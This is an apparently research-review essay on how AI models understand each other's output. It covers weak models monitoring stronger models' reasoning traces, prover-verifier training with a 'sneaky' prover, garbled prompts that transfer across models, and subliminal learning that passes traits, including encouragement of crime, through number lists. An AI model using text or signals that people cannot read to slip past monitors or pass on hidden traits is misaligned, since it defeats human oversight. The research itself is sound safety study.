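The two GPT-OSS models are clearly poor senders for their accuracy, but the evidence that more accurate models are generally worse senders is much weaker. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are also among the most accurate models overall, and they rank first and third in utility. Pooling the three tasks makes the correlation of −0.39 more negative, because senders are more accurate on MATH than on GPQA but their MATH traces have lower utility. Ranking the senders separately on each task gives correlations of about −0.25 on MATH, −0.14 on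 GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With twelve models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

The accuracies are also a questionable measure of ability. Roytburg and colleagues report 40 per cent for QwQ-32B on MATH, but Li and Goyal report 97.9 per cent on a 500-problem sample of the same benchmark. Li and Goyal allowed 32,000 tokens per answer and Roytburg and colleagues allowed 8,192, so the lower limit probably cut QwQ off before it finished. A low limit reduces the accuracy of verbose models, whose traces tend to have high utility, and so helps produce a negative correlation between accuracy and utility.

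The choice of problems may have a similar effect. The paper's main text limits the test to problems that every sender solved, but its appendix describes testing each sender's traces on all the problems that sender solved. If the appendix is correct, an inaccurate sender's traces would mostly be for easy problems, on which weak receivers also do better.

Answer leakage explains part of Kimi-K2-Thinking's lead. Without the prefixes that contain the answer, it falls from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Most other senders keep roughly the same rank on MATH and LSAT, but GPT-OSS-120B drops to last on MATH. Some leakage remains because the program that looked for answers on MATH missed about a quarter of them in a hand-checked sample.

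Roytburg and colleagues also tried traces that ended in a wrong answer. The receivers' accuracy fell by 33 points on average, partly because senders tend to go wrong on harder problems. The order of the senders stayed similar, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. This suggests that high utility doesn't only mean that an answer is easy to copy, because then the senders with the highest utility should have done the most damage when they were wrong.

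Length is harder to rule out. On MATH, first-order utility has a rank correlation of 0.83 with trace length. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of utility that length predicts, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.41. Some link with length is expected, since writing out more steps takes more words, but long traces also contain repetition. In Kimi's MATH traces, 27 per cent of sentences nearly repeat an earlier one, compared with 4.7 per cent in GPT-OSS-120B's.

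### The same ranking for other receivers

The senders ranked in much the same order whether the receiver was Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, with an average correlation of 0.90 across the tasks. Results for OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a correlation of at least 0.80 with those for each of these two receivers on every task. On a sample of 151 MATH problems, results for Llama-3.3-70B also had a correlation of at least 0.80 with those for both small receivers. The correlation with Phi-3-Mini was 0.92, even though Llama-3.3-70B alone solves about 53 percentage points more of those problems than the small receivers do.

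This stability makes the ranking more trustworthy but changes what it means. If a receiver with 70 billion parameters benefits most from the same senders as one with 3.8 billion, utility depends mainly on the sender and does not identify the steps that only a weak receiver needs.

The test with Qwen2.5-14B as receiver also gives better evidence for a family effect than most of the full-trace experiments. On the MATH sample, replacing Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B raised utility by 33 points for the four senders that Roytburg and colleagues count as Qwen-based, and by 24 points for the other eight. The Qwen-based senders moved up an average of two places in the ranking on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT. The family effect is therefore real but modest, and a sender's general quality matters more.

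### Catching errors in a stronger model's trace

Besides continuing a correct trace, a weaker model may have to judge whether a trace is correct, as a monitor does. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models a problem and a complete trace and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" if the reasoning was fully correct and "no" if it contained any mistake. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors on problems that most senders had failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the others by inserting one plausible mistake into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

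On MATH, Phi-3-Mini did better as a monitor when the sender had higher utility. It flagged 73 per cent of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors and 81 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 35 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's. Its precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, also rose with the sender's utility, with a correlation of 0.87 for natural errors and 0.90 for planted ones.

On LSAT, the benefit was mostly fewer false alarms. With planted errors, precision still rose with utility (0.82), but the share of errors that Phi-3-Mini caught did not.

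On GPQA the relation disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. The monitors were close to guessing. Phi-3-Mini scored 57 per cent on traces with planted errors and 54 per cent on those with natural ones, on a measure that weights wrong and correct traces equally and puts chance at 50 per cent. A monitor has to know some chemistry to catch a false claim about it, and a clear trace cannot supply that knowledge. Clarity may even have made errors harder for Phi-3-Mini to catch. It caught none of Kimi's natural errors and 2.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 25 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's.

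The result on MATH reversed for the weakest monitor, Llama-3.2-1B, which caught a smaller share of planted errors from senders with higher utility (a correlation of −0.75). It was right only 40 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The paper calls the MATH result robust across monitors, but that is true of precision, not of the share of errors caught. High utility seems to help a monitor that can already check individual steps, which a model with 1 billion weights apparently can't do. All of these are correlations across 11 senders, so they do not show that raising a sender's utility would make its errors easier to catch.

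### Unfinished guidance on hard problems

Li and Goyal also tested whether ten of their models could use correct but unfinished reasoning from a stronger model to solve problems they could not solve alone. They call this guidability. For each receiver, they kept the problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then placed the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a trace from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B at the start of the receiver's reasoning and let it continue. The receivers were all transformers based on Qwen or Llama models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights.

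On the mathematics problems that all ten had failed, no receiver solved more than 9.2 per cent, averaged over the four trace lengths. With 80 per cent of the trace, the best receiver solved 14.2 per cent.

Receivers scored higher, between 19.7 and 35.0 per cent, on their own lists of failed problems. Given only the first fifth of the trace, they solved 11 to 21 per cent of these problems, although 3 to 11 per cent of the prefixes contained the answer. Partial reasoning therefore seems to help with problems that are slightly too hard for a model. Some of these successes are luck, since the lists include problems that the model solves once in eight tries without help.

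Receivers also rejected good guidance. When the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model received 80 per cent of each trace, 46.2 per cent of these prefixes already contained the correct answer, but the model solved only 43.0 per cent of the problems.

Li and Goyal checked whether receivers struggled because the text came from an unfamiliar source by repeating the test on problems that each receiver always solved alone. Scores were between 98 and 100 per cent, and they conclude that the limit is the receiver's ability. The check shows that another model's text is not disruptive in itself. It does not show that the receivers could use the guidance, because a receiver that ignored it would have scored just as well on those problems.

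Results on programming problems were much better, with up to 47.3 per cent on the shared set, but much of the help came from what the trace already contained. When Li and Goyal made seven receivers answer immediately after reading 80 per cent of the trace, three did at least as well as when they could continue reasoning. With only 20 per cent of the trace, further reasoning helped some models a lot. OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4 per cent of the problems when it could continue and 10.4 per cent when it could not.

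### Distracting text

Li and Goyal's other test, recoverability, covers all 15 of their models and measures resistance to irrelevant reasoning. Each model starts on a problem it can solve. The experimenters interrupt its trace, add a short phrase of the kind models use to correct themselves, and insert the first fifth of a trace about a different problem. The score is how often the model still reaches the right answer.

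On problems that all 15 models always solved alone, the average recovery rate was 74.9 per cent. Ability did not predict the score. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4 per cent of cases, and AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, in 33.4 per cent. The weakness also passed from one model to another through training. Small Qwen2.5 models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than those that learned from QwQ-32B's or Qwen3-32B's, even though all the traces were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores by 15 to 29 points.

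The distracting text comes from the tested model itself, so this is not a test between models. But when Li and Goyal took the text from five other models instead, the score changed by less than 5 points for 14 of the 15 tested models, so the source of the text mattered little. The result may help explain why some receivers in the full-trace tests accepted faulty reasoning.

### Why complete traces did so much better

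Differences in experimental design account for most of the gap between scores below 10 per cent and the earlier finding that small receivers with a complete trace nearly match their senders. Suppose a receiver can solve 40 of 100 problems alone, 45 with most of a strong model's trace, and 97 with all of it. Testing it on all 100 problems with complete traces gives a score of 97 per cent, while testing it on only the 60 it failed alone, with unfinished traces, gives 5 out of 60, or 8 per cent.

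Li and Goyal selected problems in this second way, but their shared set was stricter and included only problems that all ten receivers had failed. They also gave receivers no more than the first 80 per cent of a trace. In Roytburg and colleagues' MATH traces, the answer typically first appeared 87 per cent of the way through, so a cut at 80 per cent usually removes it, while a complete trace includes it. The low scores are therefore the better guide to how far a weak model can build on reasoning that is beyond it.

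### Training a model to be checkable

Earlier work tried to train strong models to write for a weaker checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so the setup isolates the gap in ability better than tests across developers do.

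The prover is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.9 earns more than a correct one scored at 0.4, and any correct solution earns more than an incorrect one. Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn which phrases raise the verifier's score, and the verifier would get no training in detecting convincing mistakes.

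Kirchner and colleagues aim for two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind can produce.

They prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, assuming that the prover can be any function. Real models only approximate this. Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and training the prover against the updated verifier. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. This intelligibility was acquired, since the verifier learned from the prover's output. But people working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful solutions, which suggests that the two models had not developed a code that only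 they understood.

The checkable prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while a prover trained for correctness alone solved about 80 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to be correct and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and must keep its answer. If that answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making the solution especially convincing. The solver and translator were both built on Meta's Llama-2-7B and the verifier on Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, so the verifier differs from the other two in both size and model family.

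The translated solutions were correct on 56.9 per cent of the test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0, while a prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3. This gap probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its drop in accuracy.

The evidence that the translations are easier to check is also thin. They became shorter and more structured, and in the second round the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier. Kim and Lee did not test human readers, and a smaller verifier with 0.5 billion weights brought little visible improvement. Their faithfulness score of 99.8 per cent only measures how often the translation ends with the solver's answer.

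Most training includes no such pressure. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with three reward models, which developers use to rate outputs during training. On problems that every sender had solved, they found almost no relation between the scores and first-order utility.

### The missing traces of closed models

Outside researchers cannot run these tests on most of the leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may omit steps in the trace or explain steps the trace skipped. A receiver's score would then reflect the summary, and cutting the summary into portions would not show when the original reasoning became usable.

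Developers can test their own models, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 family, but others cannot repeat those tests. GPT-OSS is the closest public substitute for OpenAI's closed reasoning models, since anyone can run it and read its full traces. It was among the least useful senders in Roytburg and colleagues' ranking, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company's closed models write the same way.

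## Text that models understand and people do not

The tests so far used traces in ordinary language, which a person who knew the subject could read. Models can also use text that looks vague, wrong or garbled to people. Such text matters for mutual intelligibility if it works on models other than the one that produced it.

### Captions that helped a model more than people

*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) applied the term "mutual intelligibility" to people and neural networks. It used a referential game, in which a sender describes one item and a receiver must pick it out from several. Each of the 1,872 sets of items consisted of ten frames from the same scene of a video, often nearly identical, so a receiver that guessed at random would be right 10 per cent of the time.

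The receiver was CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers and gives matching pairs a high score. It picked the frame that scored highest with the caption. Some captions came from people who had seen all ten frames and been told to make the target distinguishable. ClipCap, which received only the target, generated the others by passing the output of a CLIP image encoder to the language model GPT-2.

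CLIP found the right frame 27.9 per cent of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4 per cent with human captions. With human captions, even a CLIP-based system with extra training and a modified design had reached only 22.3 per cent.

Dessì and colleagues then gave 1,044 of the sets to 36 paid participants. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| | People choose | CLIP chooses |
|---|---|---|
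| Captions by people | 54.3 | 16.3 |
| Captions by ClipCap | 12.8 | 50.0 |

CLIP scored 50.0 per cent because the researchers chose equal numbers of sets on which it had succeeded and failed with ClipCap's captions. Its real score, from the full test, is 27.9 per cent. But people barely beat chance with the same captions, although they could do the task when another person had written the caption.

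ClipCap's captions were short, generic and often wrong. One reads "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." Yet they helped CLIP tell even neighbouring frames apart. When CLIP had to choose between the target and the two frames closest to it, it was right 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

Dessì and colleagues could not explain how CLIP did this, but they note that ClipCap and the retriever both use CLIP's image encoder. If that encoder encodes some shape in a frame as a dog, ClipCap may write "dog", and the retriever may match the word to the same frame. The caption would then help CLIP find the frame even though a person would see that it was wrong. Because the two systems share an encoder, the experiment is closer to a model reading its own output than to a test between unrelated models. The human captions also put CLIP at a disadvantage because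 they often described marginal details, such as a barely visible backpack.

### Searching for a prompt with the same effect

Experimenters can also look for strange text on purpose. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from an ordinary prompt and searched for a different string that makes a model respond in nearly the same way. They measured the difference between two prompts by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

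d(p\* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)], averaged over outputs d that the model writes in response to p\*

Here p\* is the original prompt, p is the candidate, and P(d | p) is the probability that the model writes d when given p. The divergence is 0 if both prompts give every output the same probability. Suppose a model answers p\* with "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent, and answers p with "yes" 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Longer outputs give larger values, because the differences add up over the tokens.

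The search begins with 100 outputs that the model wrote in response to the original prompt, p\*, and looks for the prompt p that makes those outputs most probable. There are too many strings to try them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens. An algorithm therefore picks promising token replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how each replacement would change the probability of the outputs. It tries a sample of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

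For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search on Vicuna-7B produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The searched string was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess for 92 per cent of the 100 prompts tested.

Some of these strings keep recognizable parts of the original prompt. "Name two ways to aerate soil" became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which still contains "aerate soil" and "ways", along with *két*, Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess for this prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is fluent but leaves out the number. A garbled prompt can therefore work better than a readable one partly because it preserves more of the request.

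### Transfer to other families

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings they had found on Vicuna to 14 models, without any training on them. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt on a scale of 1 to 3. Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating for 71 of the strings, compared with 75 for Google's Gemini Pro, 67 for Mistral's small model, 63 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 62 for GPT-4, 54 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku.

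These models come from different developers and differ in training data, tokenizer and size. Belonging to the same family as Vicuna made little visible difference. Vicuna is built on Meta's Llama 2, but the two Llama 2 models in the test each got 64 top ratings, fewer than Gemini Pro.

The ratings don't show how much of the transfer came from the odd tokens. Since the search started from an English guess, recognisable words often survived, and a capable model might answer correctly from "aerate soil" and "ways" alone. The test should have included a comparison with just the readable words. It would make sense for Gemini Pro to score higher than Vicuna if part of the task was guessing what a badly garbled request meant.

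In a second test, Melamed and colleagues started the search from arbitrary tokens instead of English, using seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. These transformers share a design and learned from the same data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. Strings found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker.

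### How unreadable the prompts are

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) dispute the idea that such prompts are opaque. They searched for ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation it wrote after an ordinary passage, and analysed the 208 they found. They repeated the main experiments on five other Pythia and OLMo models, all transformers, and got similar results.

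In 73.2 per cent of cases, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. These tokens seem to be there only because the search had to fill ten places. The last token could hardly ever be deleted, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. One prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among fragments of words and punctuation, and ends with "they". The model continues "attack the body's own tissues."

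They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in turn. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer replacements that left the continuation unchanged, while some had hundreds. Tokens with few replacements tended to act as keywords, and their substitutes were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Tokens with many replacements were mostly filler, where the model needed a token but many different ones would work.

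Melamed and colleagues concluded that nearly every token in the garbled prompts mattered, because replacing one token with the marker for an unknown word generally changed the effect of these prompts more than that of ordinary ones. Trying 10,000 replacements is a better test than trying one, since a token can have many acceptable substitutes even if that marker isn't one of them.

The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 acceptable replacements, compared with 15 for the others. But the researchers already knew the continuation when they marked the tokens, so this is weaker evidence that people can understand the text than a correct prediction of the continuation would be.

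The readable parts of machine-made prompts may also be the parts that transfer between models. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the prompts that transferred best had a larger share of English words and depended less on word order. Transfer may therefore depend more on words that all these models learned from people than on a private language they share.

Some evidence from inside the models points the other way. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested two of Meta's OPT models on factual questions. Machine-made prompts raised the larger model's accuracy from 28.8 to 46.1 per cent. But human and machine-made prompts activated rather different internal units. On a scale of 100, the overlap was 13 to 26 between kinds of prompt and 33 to 66 within each kind. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models process unnatural text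 along a separate pathway. Prompts with few words in common would probably activate different units anyway, so the low overlap does not establish that such a pathway exists.

### Garbled text about invented facts

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract information from garbled text. Starting from a normal sentence S, they looked for a string x from which models could reconstruct S:

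S′ = the x that maximises Σ log P_M(S | x, t), summed over models M and reconstruction tasks t

The search started from the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks inserted. It ran on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B together and converted each candidate back to text so that both tokenizers could process it. Duan and colleagues then gave the result to other models with an ordinary question about its content.

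One set of questions was about invented entities, so models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 simple arithmetic problems. The baseline was the scrambled starting text, which has the right words in the wrong order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five models not used in the search.

| Receiver | Facts: normal | Facts: scrambled | Facts: searched | Arithmetic: normal | Arithmetic: scrambled | Arithmetic: searched |
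|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

Every receiver did better with the searched text than with the scrambled text, by 20 to 37 points. The search therefore added something that models from Meta, Google and OpenAI could all use, even though it ran on no Google or OpenAI models. This is the best evidence so far that text can look like noise to a person and still convey information to several model families the first time they see it. The models differ in tokenizer, data and size. The open ones are all transformers, although Duan and colleagues describe the models as having different architectures.

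The search may simply add better clues to the original sentence. For "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week", the result contains "The", "stock", "price", "20%" and "GoldMine" among bits of code and German. A patient reader could recover most of the sentence, although nothing in the string clearly shows that the price rose. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. This fits the keywords and fillers that Rakotonirina and colleagues found.

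They also trained models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers, and found that these models followed ordinary instructions about as well as models trained on normal instructions. This is weaker evidence of comprehension, because much of what the models learned may have come from the answers. On two sets of questions, Llama-3-8B did about as well after training with empty instructions.

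### "Lack" as a word for brevity

The garbled prompts came from an optimisation algorithm, but Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found an odd signal by asking a model for it. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-3-4B and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. After training, a request for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. Such new words are mainly a way to explain and control models.

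When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it affects models the same way another word does, even though the two words seem unrelated to people. They describe the experiment as informal. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so shared data or training methods could explain why the word works on both. A test on another developer's models would be more informative.

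The "machine-only" part also depends on the researchers' own sense of the word. A person asked to give "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and keep the reply short. But not every odd request shortens Gemma's answers. Of four other synonyms for the single-sentence word, "statement" closed 86 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, while "record" closed none of it.

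Some of Gemma's other synonyms are harder for a person to guess. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, one synonym was "tiny", and asking for "a tiny answer" closed 24 per cent of the gap. The training had started from the numbers for "single", which may explain why the synonyms were about size. The synonyms have a much weaker effect than the trained words, which closed 92 per cent of the gap on average across seven concepts, compared with 25 per cent for the most common synonym.

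### Traits that pass through number lists

The captions and prompts affected a receiver that was only given them as input. In subliminal learning, a "student" model instead picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on its output, even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, from Anthropic, the non-profit Truthful AI and other institutions, reported this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

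In the main experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, trained a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on the lists, and asked it about its favourite animal. According to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, the student named the owl over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Other animals and trees gave similar results. Students trained on number lists from badly behaved teachers also picked up a tendency to encourage crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

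The numbers contain a trace of the teacher's preference. After "412, 87", for example, a teacher that prefers owls might write 305 where one that prefers cats would write 311. Such differences are rare, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which excluding these tokens from training eliminated most of the transfer.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect inside Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They averaged a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats" and took the difference. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the activations. Adding it to the activations makes the model express the trait. A student trained on the teacher's numbers shifted in nearly the same direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher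 while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the trait.

A single steering vector may not explain everything that passes from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on unrelated data got better at counting letters, reaching 59.8 per cent accuracy. The best steering vector raised the untrained model's accuracy only from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent.

### Why shared starting weights matter

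Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, according to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

A small invented network shows how this can happen. It has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and its output for an input (x, y) is ax + by. The output for (1, 0) represents love of owls, and the input (1, 1) represents the number task. The teacher acquires the trait when a rises to 1, which also raises its output on the number task to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's output on the number task. Gradient descent raises its two weights equally until they add to 1, so both become 0.5. The student's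 output for owls is then also 0.5, although it never trained on that input.

The general argument is short for squared error and small changes. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that records how the outputs on the training text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

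Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. But the overlap may be zero or tiny, so the theorem does not guarantee a visible preference for owls.

The argument does not hold if the student has different starting weights. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the same change in its weights would have a different effect, so the overlap need not be positive. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, transfer failed between different base models.

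Blank and colleagues found further evidence that the trace is specific to a model. They used Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two transformers of similar size from different developers. They steered each model towards the same ten traits and measured how well it could then predict number lists from teachers with those traits. Steering helped when the lists came from the same model, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. They tested only prediction and did not train a student on the other model's lists.

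### Weak transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues have since found that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists from small Pythia and OLMo models and compared them with students whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did, and the median rise in probability in those cases.

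| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M, same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M, different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18 | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo-1B model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B, different starting weights and training data | 37 | 2.5 |
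| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14 | 2.5 |

Chance would seldom make more than about 6 per cent of runs successful, so every row shows some transfer. But it is usually small without shared starting weights, and the medians cover only successful runs. A few runs showed much more, including a rise of 61 points in one pair of Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues count Pythia and OLMo as different architectures, but both are transformers and their tokenizers are similar.

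Transfer between some models also worked better in one direction than the other, even when the models had the same size and design. Some checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly. This resembles the difference between strong senders and strong receivers in comprehension tests.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of on number lists. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But those probabilities included the ones for animal names, and when the researchers left these names out in a similar test, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer through probabilities therefore came from information directly about animals.

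### Absorbing a trait is not comprehension

A list of numbers gives no reason to prefer owls, so a student model that comes to prefer them from the list has not understood it. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, a Turkish news article on the work by Cloud and colleagues, reports that showing a model the teacher's outputs did not produce the preference. The student had to be trained on them, which changed its weights.

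Whether a student picks up a favourite animal from a given number list also depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that subliminal learning is typically absent when training can change all of a model's weights freely, but can become strong when those changes are restricted. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia-160M without such restrictions, so they are not always necessary.

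The order of the numbers does not always matter either. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher used each number, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists retained 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the trace seems to take different forms in different models.

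In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) used no teacher model, but still changed which animal models named as their favourite. They trained the models on uniformly random numbers and excluded certain numbers from the training signal, chosen by their predicted effect on the model's favourite animal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random seeds. No other model had written the numbers, so the change cannot have come from one model understanding another.

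## Codes that models invent to talk to each other

A search algorithm produced the garbled prompts without input from any receiver. Models can also develop a code between themselves, either by training together or by following an instruction to make up words. When people can't read such a code, they can only tell whether a receiver understands it by looking at what the receiver does with it.

### The referential game

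The referential game, which Dessì and colleagues used to test captions, works in four steps:

1. The experimenter chooses a set of items, such as ten images, and picks one of them at random as the target.
2. The sender sees the target, and often the other items too, and produces a message.
3. The receiver gets the message and all the items, with nothing to mark the target.
4. The receiver chooses an item, and the round is a success if it chooses the target.

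Because the target is random, a receiver that ignores the message is right in 1/n of the rounds with n items, or 10 per cent for ten images. A score reliably above 1/n means that the message contained information about the target and the receiver used it, even if no person can read the message. Over 300 rounds, chance typically moves a score of 10 per cent by only about 1.7 points, so even 20 per cent is clear evidence. But the game does not show how much the receiver understood. If the target is the only image that contains anything blue, a signal for "blue" is enough to identify it.

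The game goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* analysed signalling. According to *Lexical Consensus* (2026), Lewis treated meaning as a solution to a recurring coordination problem. Suppose a lookout sees an enemy approach by land or by sea and can light one lantern or two. One for land and two for sea works perfectly, and the reverse works just as well, provided the lookout and the defenders use the same code.

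With n items and n signals, there are n! perfect codes, or 3,628,800 for ten items. Two models that train together only need to settle on one of them, and small accidents early in training can decide which. If two pairs settle on codes at random, they have a 1/n chance of using the same signal for a given item. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will therefore score 1/n on average, the same as guessing, although each pair scores 100 per cent on its own.

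Cross-play means pairing models that trained apart. If models score high with their training partners but only at chance in cross-play, this indicates that their code is an arbitrary convention. If they also score high in cross-play, they must have had something in common before the pairing, such as similar training data or a shared human language.

### Vision networks that learned a shared code

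Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with networks of different architectures, reported in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*. They used seven image-recognition networks with 21 to 133 million weights each. Four were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and three were transformers. Six had trained on the image collection ImageNet and one on a smaller collection, COCO. These networks are much smaller than current models and do not process language.

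Mahaut and colleagues left the networks unchanged and trained only small added layers. The sender's layer turned its network's output into a message, which was a list of 16 or 64 numbers. The receiver's layer turned each of 64 candidate images into a list of the same length, and the receiver chose the image whose list was closest in direction to the message. After each round, training adjusted both layers to make the right choice more likely.

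The table shows the percentage of correct choices with messages of 64 numbers. Chance is 1.6 per cent in the first two columns and 3.1 per cent in the last, where the receiver had to pick the right picture from 32 of the same kind of thing, such as magpies.

| | Familiar kinds of object | Unseen kinds of object | Images of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network as sender and receiver | 98.6 | 94.8 | 47.4 |
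| Two different networks | 99.2 | 82.2 | 48.6 |
| All seven trained as a group | 98.2 | 72.2 | 36.5 |

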